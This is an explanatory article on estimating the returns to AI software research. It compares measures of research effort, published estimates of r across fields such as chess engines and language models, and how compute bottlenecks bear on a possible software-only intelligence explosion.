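No boundary around the research being counted is quite right, because ideas cross it. Economists call the benefits of other people's research spillovers. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the residual connection, which adds the input of a network layer to its output and makes networks with many layers easier to train. Transformers rely on residual connections, which owe a great deal to work in computer vision. A count of language papers omits that work, but adding every vision paper would wrongly include many that have nothing to do with language models.

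Other fields have the same problem. For *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors looked for industries in which they could compare research effort with progress. Erdil and colleagues recount that the economists had a good record of the falling price of light but left it out because they did not know how to construct a series that included all the relevant research, since electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper.

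Leaving some effort out biases r only if that effort grew at a different rate from the rest, as it probably did in AI. Ho and Whitfill think the number of researchers and the supply of compute both grew more slowly in universities than in AI companies. Companies own a growing share of the world's large computing clusters, and universities produce a shrinking share of notable models.

Suppose software doubled three times while research effort doubled three times in laboratories and once in universities. Counting only the laboratories gives an r of 1. But if universities contributed as much to progress as laboratories did, overall effort doubled only about twice and r is 1.5, so the laboratory-only estimate is too low. The bias is smaller if academic ideas matter less, which is possible because many of them may not work at the scale of the largest models.

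### Laboratory staff

Recent estimates rely heavily on headcount at AI laboratories, because their staff build the leading models. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 log points (2.3-fold) a year between 2022 and 2025. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data on AI laboratories and, according to Tadepalli, reports that headcount has grown by roughly 140 per cent (0.88 log points) a year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Tadepalli himself uses 0.86, with a range from 0.64 to 1.15. These figures describe the same small group of companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they covered different ones.

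These headcount figures cover all employees, including salespeople, lawyers and support staff. A company whose product suddenly becomes popular may well hire these employees faster than it hires researchers. If so, headcount overstates the growth of research effort, and the estimate of r is too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks laboratories to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately.

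A headcount also leaves out changes in the quality of researchers. A laboratory that more than doubles its staff every year may struggle to keep finding people as good as its first recruits. Effort then grows more slowly than headcount, and r again comes out too low. Rising pay and prestige could instead attract stronger researchers than the field had before, in which case r comes out too high.

### Research spending

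Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Without this step, a pay rise would look like extra research. The correction matters most in a large field, where extra spending partly bids up wages. It doesn't fully account for differences in researcher quality, because the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one.

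Research spending pays for equipment as well as labour. Chan and colleagues point out that the r from Bloom's team therefore applies when both grow together. In a software-only explosion, only labour grows, so the relevant r is lower.

Wages are a poor guide to prices in AI research, because so much of the money goes on compute, which gets cheaper while wages do not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the general rule:

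growth of effort = growth of spending − growth of input prices

The growth of input prices is an average across all inputs, weighted by how much the laboratory spends on each. Suppose a laboratory triples its spending in a year (1.10 log points) and divides the money equally between staff and compute. Wages rise by 10 per cent and the price of compute falls by 30 per cent. Average input prices then fall by 0.13 log points, and subtracting that change from the growth in spending gives effort growth of 1.23 log points. Adjusting only for wages would give 1.00. No ready-made price index exists for AI research, and the paper found estimates of some companies' spending on research compute but no series over time.

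### Labour and compute combined

Ho and Whitfill's second measure avoids publications altogether. It combines OpenAI's staff with its compute:

growth of effort = s · (growth of compute) + (1 − s) · (growth of staff)

The weight s is the percentage by which effort rises when compute rises by 1 per cent and staff numbers stay the same. Nobody can observe s directly, so Ho and Whitfill use compute's share of research costs instead. This works if the company divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on compute adds as much progress as the last dollar spent on staff. If such a company spends twice as much on compute as on staff, 1 per cent more compute costs twice as much as 1 per cent more staff, and so adds twice as much progress. If the weights on compute and staff also add up to 1, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles effort, each weight equals that input's share of the cost.

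In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share of the total was 1 / (1 + 0.7), or 0.59. Ho and Whitfill then got about 0.75 from a more careful calculation that counted only the pay of research staff, included their shares in the company, and covered a broader set of research costs. They use the midpoint, 0.67. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a separate estimate consistent with this, that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

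OpenAI's spending on compute grew by about 1.3 log points per year, so

growth of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

The answer would be 1.12 with a compute share of 0.59 and 1.19 with a share of 0.75. The exact share makes little difference to this measure because staff and compute grew at fairly similar rates. It matters much more when compute stops growing, since a large share means extra labour alone achieves less.

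| Measure | Factor per year | Log points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff, 2022 to 2025 | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| Headcount of AI laboratories since late 2022, as Tadepalli reports it | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute, 2022 to 2025 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| The world's AI chips, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports it | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute combined | 3.2 | 1.15 |

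The combined measure also has weaknesses. The figure of 1.3 describes spending on compute, and a dollar buys more compute each year, so the amount of compute probably grew faster than that. This would make measured effort too low and r too high. The cost shares are also reliable only if OpenAI could buy as many chips as it wanted. When chips are scarce, a company may have to spend less on compute than it would like, and the cost share then understates how much compute matters. The share can also be wrong if managers misjudge the value of compute, because it reflects their beliefs about that value.

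Most research compute goes to experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of models, and the other 90 per cent to training that did not directly produce a public model. It is unclear how OpenAI divided that 90 per cent between different kinds of experiment.

The two growth rates also cover different periods. The data on OpenAI's staff and compute start in 2022, but Ho and Whitfill compare this growth in effort with software growth of 1.1 log points per year, a rate based on language models from 2012 to 2023. If software has improved faster since 2023, as several newer estimates suggest, their estimate of r is too low.

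### A year's effort and all effort so far

All the growth rates in the table compare one year's effort, or one year's stock of staff or chips, with the next. Eth and Davidson, however, define r by cumulative effort. Tadepalli shows why the running total matters by adding up the Jones law over time. In the notation used here, with A₀ for software efficiency at the start, the result is

A^β = A₀^β + β · θ · ∫ E^λ dt

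The integral is the total of all effort since the start, after allowing for duplication.

Annual and cumulative effort grow at the same rate under steady growth, but not after a sudden boom. Suppose annual effort grew by 0.2 log points per year for decades and then by 0.86 per year for three years. Annual effort would be 13 times as high as before the boom, but cumulative effort would be less than 4 times as high, having grown by an average of 0.45 log points per year. Dividing software growth by 0.86 would give about half the r that dividing by 0.45 would.

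The figures for laboratory staff come from a boom. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* states that dividing annual software growth by annual growth in effort gives the true return only if software has been growing at a constant rate. Its authors think past progress was steady enough to make this reasonable, but they don't expect the condition to hold if AI systems begin to accelerate research.

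### When AI systems do part of the work

Most of the errors discussed so far make estimates of r too low, but measuring effort by headcount makes them too high once AI systems do some of the research. If a laboratory keeps the same staff and gives each person a team of coding agents, its research effort rises while its headcount doesn't change. An analyst who relied on headcount would wrongly attribute the resulting progress to unusually high returns.

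*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore divides effort into three inputs: people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. The growth of effort is the average of their growth rates, weighted by spending:

growth of effort = S_people · g_people + S_experiments · g_experiments + S_AI · g_AI

Each S is an input's share of total research spending, and each g is that input's growth rate. The reasoning is the same as for the compute share above.

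The third input may already be important. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That is a rise of 4.6 log points, and the amount of compute rose even more if OpenAI's total research compute also grew. The effect on total effort depends on S_AI, the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. If S_AI was 1 per cent, the rise would add about 0.05 log points over the six months. At 10 per cent it would add 0.46, nearly as much as people and experiments normally add together in half a year. The share of compute can't have started above 1 per cent if it grew 100-fold, but OpenAI did not publish its level.

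*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no data on how much any laboratory spends on running AI researchers. Its authors assume that AI researchers' share of spending is still low and set the growth of total effort at 1.1 log points per year, but they acknowledge that the current rate could be much higher. They ask laboratories to publish their spending on each of the three inputs over time, along with total research spending and a suitable price index. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report the same three-way split. Chan's co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, and both companies would have to supply the figures under such a rule.

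Even the full split would measure only how much compute the AI researchers use, when a better model can do more research with the same compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a correction:

effective AI researchers = K · C^γ

K is the compute used to run the AI models, C is their capability, and γ is the value of greater capability relative to more compute. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and puts γ at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. One extra point on the index would be equivalent to 16 to 35 per cent more compute. This range is shaky because it combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

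## Calculating the returns, and the published results

Published central values of r for software range from about 0.8 to 3.5. The spread comes partly from real differences between fields and partly from how analysts calculate r from their data. Erdil and colleagues describe several ways of doing this, and the published estimates mostly use three of them. An analyst who has only average growth rates can divide one by the other, or combine them with prior assumptions about the Jones law. An analyst with a detailed history of a field can fit the law to that history directly.

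### Dividing one growth rate by the other

Under steady growth, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. The same division works with doubling times, turned upside down:

r = (time for research effort to double) / (time for software to double)

Erdil and colleagues had an average rate of software progress for each of four fields. Two are branches of AI. The others are SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a list of true-or-false conditions, and linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest diet that meets nutritional targets. Effort is the number of unique authors in each field. In the table below, the doubling times for authors are calculated from the other two columns.

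| Field and period | Software doubles every | Authors double every | r by division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012 to 2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015 to 2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997 to 2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998 to 2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 |

A field can have a high r and still progress slowly. Linear programming software took more than six years to double in efficiency, compared with nine months for computer vision. Yet linear programming has a slightly higher r, because the number of people working on it grew so slowly.

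The r for SAT solvers is the highest in the table but deserves the least trust, because it comes from the loosest measurement. Its source concluded that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware to get a two-year doubling time for software.

Division gives the right answer if software and effort both grow at constant rates. It also works when the rates vary if effort keeps rising and λ is large enough, but λ is probably below 1 in most research. When λ is small and growth is uneven, the result can be badly wrong.

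### Starting from a prior

The Jones law has three unknown constants, θ, β and λ. An analyst needs at least four measurements of A to determine them, and more if the law includes randomness. An average growth rate uses only two measurements, from the start and end of the period, so countless combinations of the constants would produce the same rate.

Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, in which an analyst starts with a probability distribution, called a prior, and revises it in the light of data. The calculation has four steps:

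1. Add a random term to the Jones law, so that the same effort can produce more or less progress by chance.
2. Choose a prior for each constant.
3. For each combination of constants, work out how likely the observed growth in software would have been, given the research effort over the period.
4. Give more weight to the combinations that make the observed growth likelier, and read off the resulting distribution of λ/β.

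The priors for β and λ were deliberately vague, each with a median of 1 and a 90 per cent range from 0.08 to 12.7. Their ratio, r, therefore also had a median of 1, with a 90 per cent range from 0.027 to 37.5. Before any data were included, r was equally likely to be above or below the threshold.

For computer vision, updating on a single growth rate narrows that range to between 0.82 and 2.42, with a median of 1.44. The top of the range was about 1,400 times the bottom before the update and about 3 times the bottom afterward. The prior explains part of this narrowing. Erdil and colleagues chose the prior for the pace of progress so that steady exponential growth in both software and effort would be the typical outcome, because they had observed this pattern in many fields. Under steady growth, r is the ratio of the two growth rates, so the Bayesian median tends to be close to the value found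 by dividing them.

The prior also seems to pull the estimates towards its centre, since all four medians lie between 1 and the result of the division. For computer vision, r falls only from 1.45 to 1.44, but for linear programming it falls from 1.51 to 1.08. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prior matters a good deal. If software improved much more slowly than the prior implies, the calculation attributes part of the shortfall to diminishing returns, which lowers r.

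The separate exponents remain very uncertain. For computer vision, the 90 per cent range for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0. In all four fields the median λ is above 1, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. One would expect it to less than double, because some work would be duplicated. Ho and Whitfill also found values above 1 in their own estimates and call them unrealistic. They hope the ratio of the exponents is still about right even though the individual values are not.

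A single growth rate can't show whether progress slowed as software improved, or whether it sped up when more people joined the field. β and λ describe these two effects, so a single rate can't test the Jones law. It also can't show that the number of authors is a better measure of effort than papers or spending, or that effort made any difference. The 90 per cent ranges are valid only if the law holds and the measure of effort is good, and Erdil and colleagues warn that the ranges understate the real uncertainty.

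Ho and Whitfill used the same Bayesian method in 2025, with counts of papers as the measure of effort. They estimated an r of 1.26 for computer vision (90 per cent range 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). The language-model result is the most favourable published evidence for an explosion from the field that matters most, because even the bottom of its range is above 1. However, its reliability depends on how well the count of language-processing papers measures research effort.

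### Fitting a time series: the Stockfish study

Chess software has much better records. Stockfish is one of the strongest chess engines, and its code is open, so anyone can propose a change. Its developers regularly measure how much stronger it has become in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of software progress for the decade or so from 2013, and a daily record of tests, which they used to measure effort.

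They first converted playing strength into software efficiency. An engine plays better when it has more time to think, and the Stockfish project publishes an estimate of how many Elo points a given speed-up is worth. From this they derived the rule

growth in A = e^(Elo gain / 143)

A new version of Stockfish that gains 99 points on the same hardware counts as a doubling of A, because the old version would need twice the computing time to play as well.

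Each test requires a proposed change and the computing time to try it, so the count of tests measures cognitive labour and experiment compute together.

Erdil and colleagues next added random variation to the Jones law. They used a distribution that allows for occasional large leaps forward, because ordinary random variation did not suit Stockfish, whose efficiency jumped in 2020 when developers added a small neural network to judge positions. They then used maximum likelihood estimation to find the values of β and λ that made the recorded history most likely. To see how uncertain those values were, they repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data.

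| Quantity | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β (idea difficulty) | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ (duplication parameter) | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

With these values, doubling the number of tests raises the pace of progress by 31 per cent, and each doubling of efficiency lowers it by 28 per cent. The estimate of r is just below the threshold, by a little more than one standard error. Tadepalli converts the standard error into a range of 0.53 to 1.12 for r. In a closed loop with these exponents, each doubling of software would take only about 6 per cent longer than the last.

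Dividing growth rates can be misleading, as the same data show. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. The error probably arises because dividing the rates treats all progress as the result of growth in effort. If a new project ran the same number of tests every year, its software would still improve as the tests accumulated, but the growth rate of effort would be zero and the division would give an infinite r. Stockfish is a milder case, since its effort grew slowly compared with its software's efficiency.

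The error can also go the other way, as it does during a hiring boom, so the chess result doesn't justify dividing every other estimate by three. But it shows that an r calculated from average growth rates can be wrong by that much, even when both rates are accurate.

### Why Epoch AI trusts chess most

Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight than the four Bayesian ones because chess has the best data. It is the only one of the five fields where the researchers could check that their measure of effort was related to progress. However, the chess engine Stockfish is an unusual comparison for AI research, because its developers can test a small change by playing many quick games, while an improvement to a language model may be measurable only in an expensive training run.

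Erdil and colleagues made this check by comparing the fitted law with a version in which λ is 0, so that effort has no effect on progress. If effort had no effect, an improvement in fit as large as the one they found would occur by chance only about 0.4 per cent of the time. They also fitted both versions to the first 80 per cent of the data and compared their predictions for the rest. The version with effort assigned the later data about 16 times the probability that the other version did. The researchers still call this evidence weaker than they would like. They chose the 80 per cent cut-off so that the first part would include the 2020 jump. Otherwise, the comparison would have depended mainly on which version happened to allow for big jumps.

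A long series isn't enough by itself. For the whole American economy, Erdil and colleagues used the data of Bloom, Jones and their co-authors, which give productivity and the number of researchers for every year from 1948 to 2014. Here the version with effort did not fit significantly better. A chance result as good would occur about 13 per cent of the time, and 6 of the 100 resampled fits gave a negative λ, as if more researchers slowed progress down. Productivity and research effort both rose so smoothly that their correlation was 0.974. When two series move together like this, the useful number of observations for telling β and λ apart shrinks to

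n × (1 − correlation²)

The 66 yearly changes in the American data provide only about as much information as 3 independent observations. Steady growth makes returns easy to calculate by division, but it makes the Jones law hard to test. Chess allowed a better check of the law because the number of tests rose and fell, and efficiency didn't simply follow the same pattern.

The chess estimate has weaknesses too. Volunteers may run more tests when the engine seems easy to improve. In that case, progress would affect effort as well as the other way around, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Economists usually address this problem by finding a variable that affects progress only through effort, but Erdil and colleagues looked for one and found none. They also report that β, λ and r change substantially depending on whether the model assumes that research done at the same time shares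 the same good or bad luck.

### The published values side by side

None of the values below is adjusted for a fixed stock of chips or for gains in ability. The chess range is a 95 per cent interval, and the others are 90 per cent intervals.

| Field | Study | Method and measure of effort | r | Range | What became more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Erdil and colleagues | Time series, tests | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Running the program |
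| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | Bayesian, authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Training, in compute |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | Bayesian, authors | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | Training, in data |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | Bayesian, authors | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | Running the program |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | Bayesian, authors | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | Running the program |
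| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | Bayesian, papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Training, in compute |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Bayesian, papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Training, in compute |

Six of the seven central values are above 1, but they are not independent evidence, because all six use the same Bayesian method with the same kind of prior and similar publication records, and two of them concern the same field. Epoch AI describes the 2024 results above 1 as statistically insignificant. This is a little too cautious for SAT solvers, whose whole range is above 1, but the data in that field are too poor for this to matter much.

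Returns in software look high compared with those in the economy as a whole. Bloom and his co-authors' figures for American productivity imply an r of about 0.32, and the refit by Erdil and colleagues gives about 0.25. At those values, research effort would have to double three or four times to double productivity once. For computer hardware, Davidson estimates an r of about 5 to 7. Because r varies more than tenfold between fields, its value in a neighbouring field is weak evidence about AI research.

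### Why r = 1 is not always the dividing line

The equation E = c · A, which puts the threshold at 1, holds strictly only for inference efficiency, whereas the estimates for computer vision and language models concern training. An exponent, η, can allow for the difference:

E = c · A^η

The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λη − β), and growth accelerates only if λη is greater than β, or

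λ/β > 1/η

Tadepalli includes an exponent of this kind in his model. If doubling training efficiency doubles the effective number of researchers, η is 1 and the threshold for r stays at 1. If it raises that number by only about 40 per cent, η is 0.5 and the threshold is 2, which is higher than any of the AI estimates in the table. If it quadruples the number, η is 2 and the threshold is 0.5, which even the chess value exceeds. The computer vision estimate of 1.4 therefore implies accelerating progress only if η is above about 0.7, and η can't be estimated from the vision data.

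The reinforcement learning figure has a further problem because it measures sample efficiency. A program that learns a game from half as many attempts is cheaper to train if attempts are the main cost, but it may need just as much compute as before to play. An r of 1.6 means that research in this field had high returns, but it doesn't measure how much the gains would help to run more AI researchers.

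For chess engines, SAT solvers and linear programming, A does measure how much computation it takes to run the software. But these programs don't do research, so a faster chess engine can't write the next one. Their values of r measure how quickly new ideas became harder to find in those fields, so they are relevant to AI only if AI research is similar.

### A calculation from one laboratory's inputs

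Ho and Whitfill also divided the growth of software, 1.1 log points a year, by the combined growth of OpenAI's compute and staff:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The calculation assumes constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles effort), so λ has to include any loss from duplicated work. The result applies to a company whose staff and compute grow together, but the two would not grow together in a software-only explosion.

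An r of 0.96 is practically on the threshold, and about half the 1.89 that Ho and Whitfill got for language models when they measured research effort by papers. Both estimates start from much the same rate of software progress, so the gap comes mostly from how fast effort grew. An r of 1.89 implies that effort grew by a little over half a log point a year, and OpenAI's inputs grew about twice as fast. Neither measure of effort is clearly better, since both leave out part of the research.

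If staff were the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or 1.29, and if spending on compute were the only input, it would be 0.85. Uncertainty about the rate of software progress changes r more. The 2024 study of language models gave an interval of 0.58 to 1.85 log points a year, and dividing both ends by 1.15 gives an r between 0.5 and 1.6.

### How far r moves with the rate of software progress

That interval doesn't include the faster rates that other researchers have since found. To isolate their effect, one can hold the growth of effort at 0.86 log points a year, Tadepalli's figure for staff at leading laboratories, and change only the growth of software. The last column repeats the calculation with 1.15 log points a year, the figure for OpenAI's staff and compute combined.

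| Software growth per year | Log points per year | r if effort grows by 0.86 | r if effort grows by 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.10 | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| 6-fold | 1.79 | 2.08 | 1.56 |
| 60-fold | 4.09 | 4.76 | 3.56 |

Software needs to improve about 2.4-fold a year for r to reach 1 if effort grows by 0.86, and about 3.2-fold if effort grows by 1.15. The conventional rate of roughly 3-fold a year falls between these figures, so whether r is above or below 1 depends on whether effort is measured by staff alone or by staff and compute together. At 6-fold a year, r is well above 1 on either measure.

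The 6-fold rate is the main result of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose intervals run from 2-fold to 50-fold. With effort growing by 0.86, these limits give r values of 0.81 and 4.5. The 60-fold rate is the top of MIRI's range for catching up with existing models, so the r of 4.76 it gives probably overstates the returns to frontier research, perhaps by a lot.

One advantage of MIRI's figures is that they cover much the same years as the laboratory headcounts, whereas the 3-fold rate mostly describes earlier years.

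The rate could also be slower. Tadepalli's average of 0.92 log points a year gives efficiency returns of 1.07. The lowest estimate in that average, 0.09, would give an r of about 0.1 on its own.

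## Adjusting for a fixed stock of computing power

The published estimates of r cover years when researchers' computing power was growing. Researchers used much of it to test ideas, so if research effort is measured by counting authors, some of the progress attributed to them may have come from the added computing power. In a software-only explosion, the number of AI systems doing research grows while the computing power for experiments does not, and Eth and Davidson concede that most of the software gains might then stop.

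How far r should fall depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Published models differ widely on this. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to research, partly because this is plausible and partly because it keeps the algebra simple. In that model, a million extra AI researchers would add nothing. Tadepalli leaves the compute bottleneck to future research, so his results don't account for it.

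### A smooth trade-off

In the mild version of the objection, labour can always make up for missing compute, but not very efficiently. Economists usually represent this with a Cobb-Douglas function:

E = X^s · L^(1 − s)

X is experiment compute, L is cognitive labour, and s is the weight on compute, which Ho and Whitfill estimate at about 0.67 from OpenAI's costs. Doubling both inputs doubles effort, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 2^0.33, or about 1.26.

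Once AI does all the cognitive labour, L grows in proportion to A while X stays constant. The Jones law becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^((1 − s)·λ − β)

and growth accelerates only if

(1 − s) · r > 1

With s at 0.67, r has to exceed 3 for a software-only intelligence explosion. The correction lowers Ho and Whitfill's r for language models from 1.89 to 0.62, and the estimate from OpenAI's own inputs from 0.96 to 0.32. Ho and Whitfill point out that it puts all their estimates below 1. The top of the range for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.06, just above 1.

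The 0.62 may be too generous. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting papers, and cutting r by two thirds is right if papers track labour and compute together. Suppose instead that papers track only labour, and that compute grew as fast as OpenAI's spending on it. An r of 1.89 implies that the number of papers grew by 0.58 log points a year, so

(1 − s) · r = 0.33 × 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.58) = 0.34

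The result is lower because the paper count would have missed the input that grew faster.

On the other hand, the weight of 0.67 rests on the assumption that companies divide their budgets well between researchers and chips. One critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output by about 50 per cent, while doubling its chips would raise it by only 18 per cent, although the company spends more on chips. Those guesses imply a compute weight of about 0.3, which would reduce the estimate of 1.89 to about 1.3, a smaller reduction than a weight of 0.67 gives.

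Eth and Davidson make a smaller correction than Ho and Whitfill do. They lower their best guess for r, which already allows for better abilities, from about 1 to 4 down to about 0.5 to 2. In a separate and more detailed set of guesses, Davidson started with an r of 4. He lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy ideas at each new scale of hardware. For the second step he multiplied by 9/16, because Epoch AI had found a doubling time of 9 months for image recognition, while OpenAI had found 16 months in a study that held the level of performance fixed.

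The first deduction, from 4 to 3, looks small. In a Cobb-Douglas model, it implies a compute weight of 0.25, well below the 0.59 to 0.75 that OpenAI's costs suggest.

### Dividing past progress between people and hardware

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated the weight on compute without using budgets. He asked how much more slowly researchers at a leading laboratory would work with a tenth of their compute, once they had time to adapt. Based on his own guesses and a few poll questions, he settled on 2.5 times more slowly. The weight s must then satisfy 10^s = 2.5, so s is about 0.4.

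He estimated that software had recently improved 3- to 4-fold a year while hardware grew 4-fold. Staff roughly tripled each year, but he thought their average quality fell, so he counted the increase as a doubling. He then reduced the doubling to 2^0.7, or about 1.6-fold, because twice as many people achieve less than the same people working at twice the speed.

The contributions to the growth of effort, in log points a year, are then:

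- hardware: 0.4 × ln(4) = 0.55
- labour: 0.6 × ln(1.6) = 0.28

On these numbers, hardware accounted for about two thirds of the growth in research effort. If software improved 3.5-fold a year, r is 1.25 / 0.84, or 1.5. Multiplying by labour's weight of 0.6 gives 0.9, just below the threshold.

Greenblatt first got a more favourable answer because he compared the factors by which software and effort multiplied in a year, instead of their growth rates. This made his result depend on the arbitrary choice of a year as the period. A reader worked through the algebra and got 0.9, and Greenblatt agreed with the correction.

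Small changes in the assumptions change the 0.9 estimate substantially. If software improved 4-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, the result is 0.99. If researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 3 times more slowly instead of 2.5 times, it is 0.72. The estimate also assumes that doubling software efficiency helps as much as doubling every researcher's speed. If it only doubles the number of researchers, Greenblatt's discount for parallel work also applies, and the result is 0.63. He made the estimate to see whether history favoured an explosion, and given this sensitivity, history doesn't clearly favour either side.

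### A ceiling on what labour can add

In a Cobb-Douglas model, output has no upper limit, because enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Davidson points out that this can't hold at the extreme. If researchers thought ten billion times as fast, they would spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments. More labour would achieve nothing, more compute would be very valuable, and s would be close to 1.

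A function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES) lets the importance of each input change in this way:

E = [s · X^ρ + (1 − s) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Effort then approaches a ceiling of s^(1/ρ) · X.

Suppose ρ is −0.4 (a σ of about 0.71), the two inputs have equal weights, and X and L both start at 1. The ceiling is then 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7.

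| Cognitive labour multiplied by | Effort with σ = 1 | Effort with ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 4.9 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 5.6 |
| Any amount | No limit | 5.7 |

With λ at 1, research could therefore never be more than about 6 times as fast as it was at the start, and with λ below 1 the limit is lower. Most of the gain comes early, and the last thousandfold increase in the table adds less than the first tenfold increase.

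The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. It is 32 if ρ is −0.2 and 2 if ρ is −1. It also depends on the weights. If ρ is −0.4, raising the compute weight to 0.67 lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.7.

Progress can still accelerate for a while below a ceiling. It does so whenever r times labour's current share of the contribution to effort exceeds 1. In the example, labour's share starts at one half and falls as labour grows, so progress can accelerate only if r is above 2. If r is 3, progress accelerates until labour has grown about 5.7-fold and then slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such temporary accelerations growth spurts.

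### What four companies' budgets suggest

Economists have estimated σ many times, but mostly for industries other than AI. Davidson's discussion of the bottleneck includes an estimate from a 2014 study of manufacturing plants by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, but he doubts that such figures carry over to AI research. One reason for doubt is that a factory worker without a machine may be unable to do the job at all, while a researcher who is short of compute can think harder about which experiment to run. However, σ could also be lower in AI research than in a factory.

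Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate for AI research itself. They first worked out what each value of σ implies for an explosion on fixed chips:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − s) · r > 1 |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

The last condition means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. So if σ is below 1, their model more or less rules out an explosion.

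They estimated σ from how AI companies divide their money, assuming, as Ho and Whitfill did, that the last dollar spent on labour adds as much as the last dollar spent on compute. With CES production, this implies

ln(X / L) = constant + σ · ln(w / q)

where w is the wage and q is the price of a unit of compute. If σ is 2 and wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, the company will use 2 per cent more compute per worker. Plotting compute per worker against relative prices, both in logarithms, gives a line whose slope is σ.

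The data consist of 27 yearly observations: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database, and include employees who do no research. Wages come from company accounts where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu based the price of compute on the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. They treated human staff as the only source of cognitive labour before 2025.

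This first version gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means labour and compute are strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. If the two inputs were complements, the companies should have spent a growing share on staff to keep labour from becoming the bottleneck.

The second version assumes that only experiments near the scale of the largest models are useful. The number of these that a company can run is

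M = x · X / T

where T is the compute used to train its leading models and x reflects how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-scale one, x is 1,000. Replacing X with M in the production function adds a term to the equation:

ln(X / L) = constant + σ · ln(w / q) + (1 − σ) · ln(T)

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At 0, researchers and experiments are perfect complements, so adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

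The answer changes because experiments became more expensive even as each unit of compute became cheaper. Training runs grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the first version, they appear to be buying more compute because it is cheap, whereas in the second they appear to be paying more because they can't do without it.

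Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
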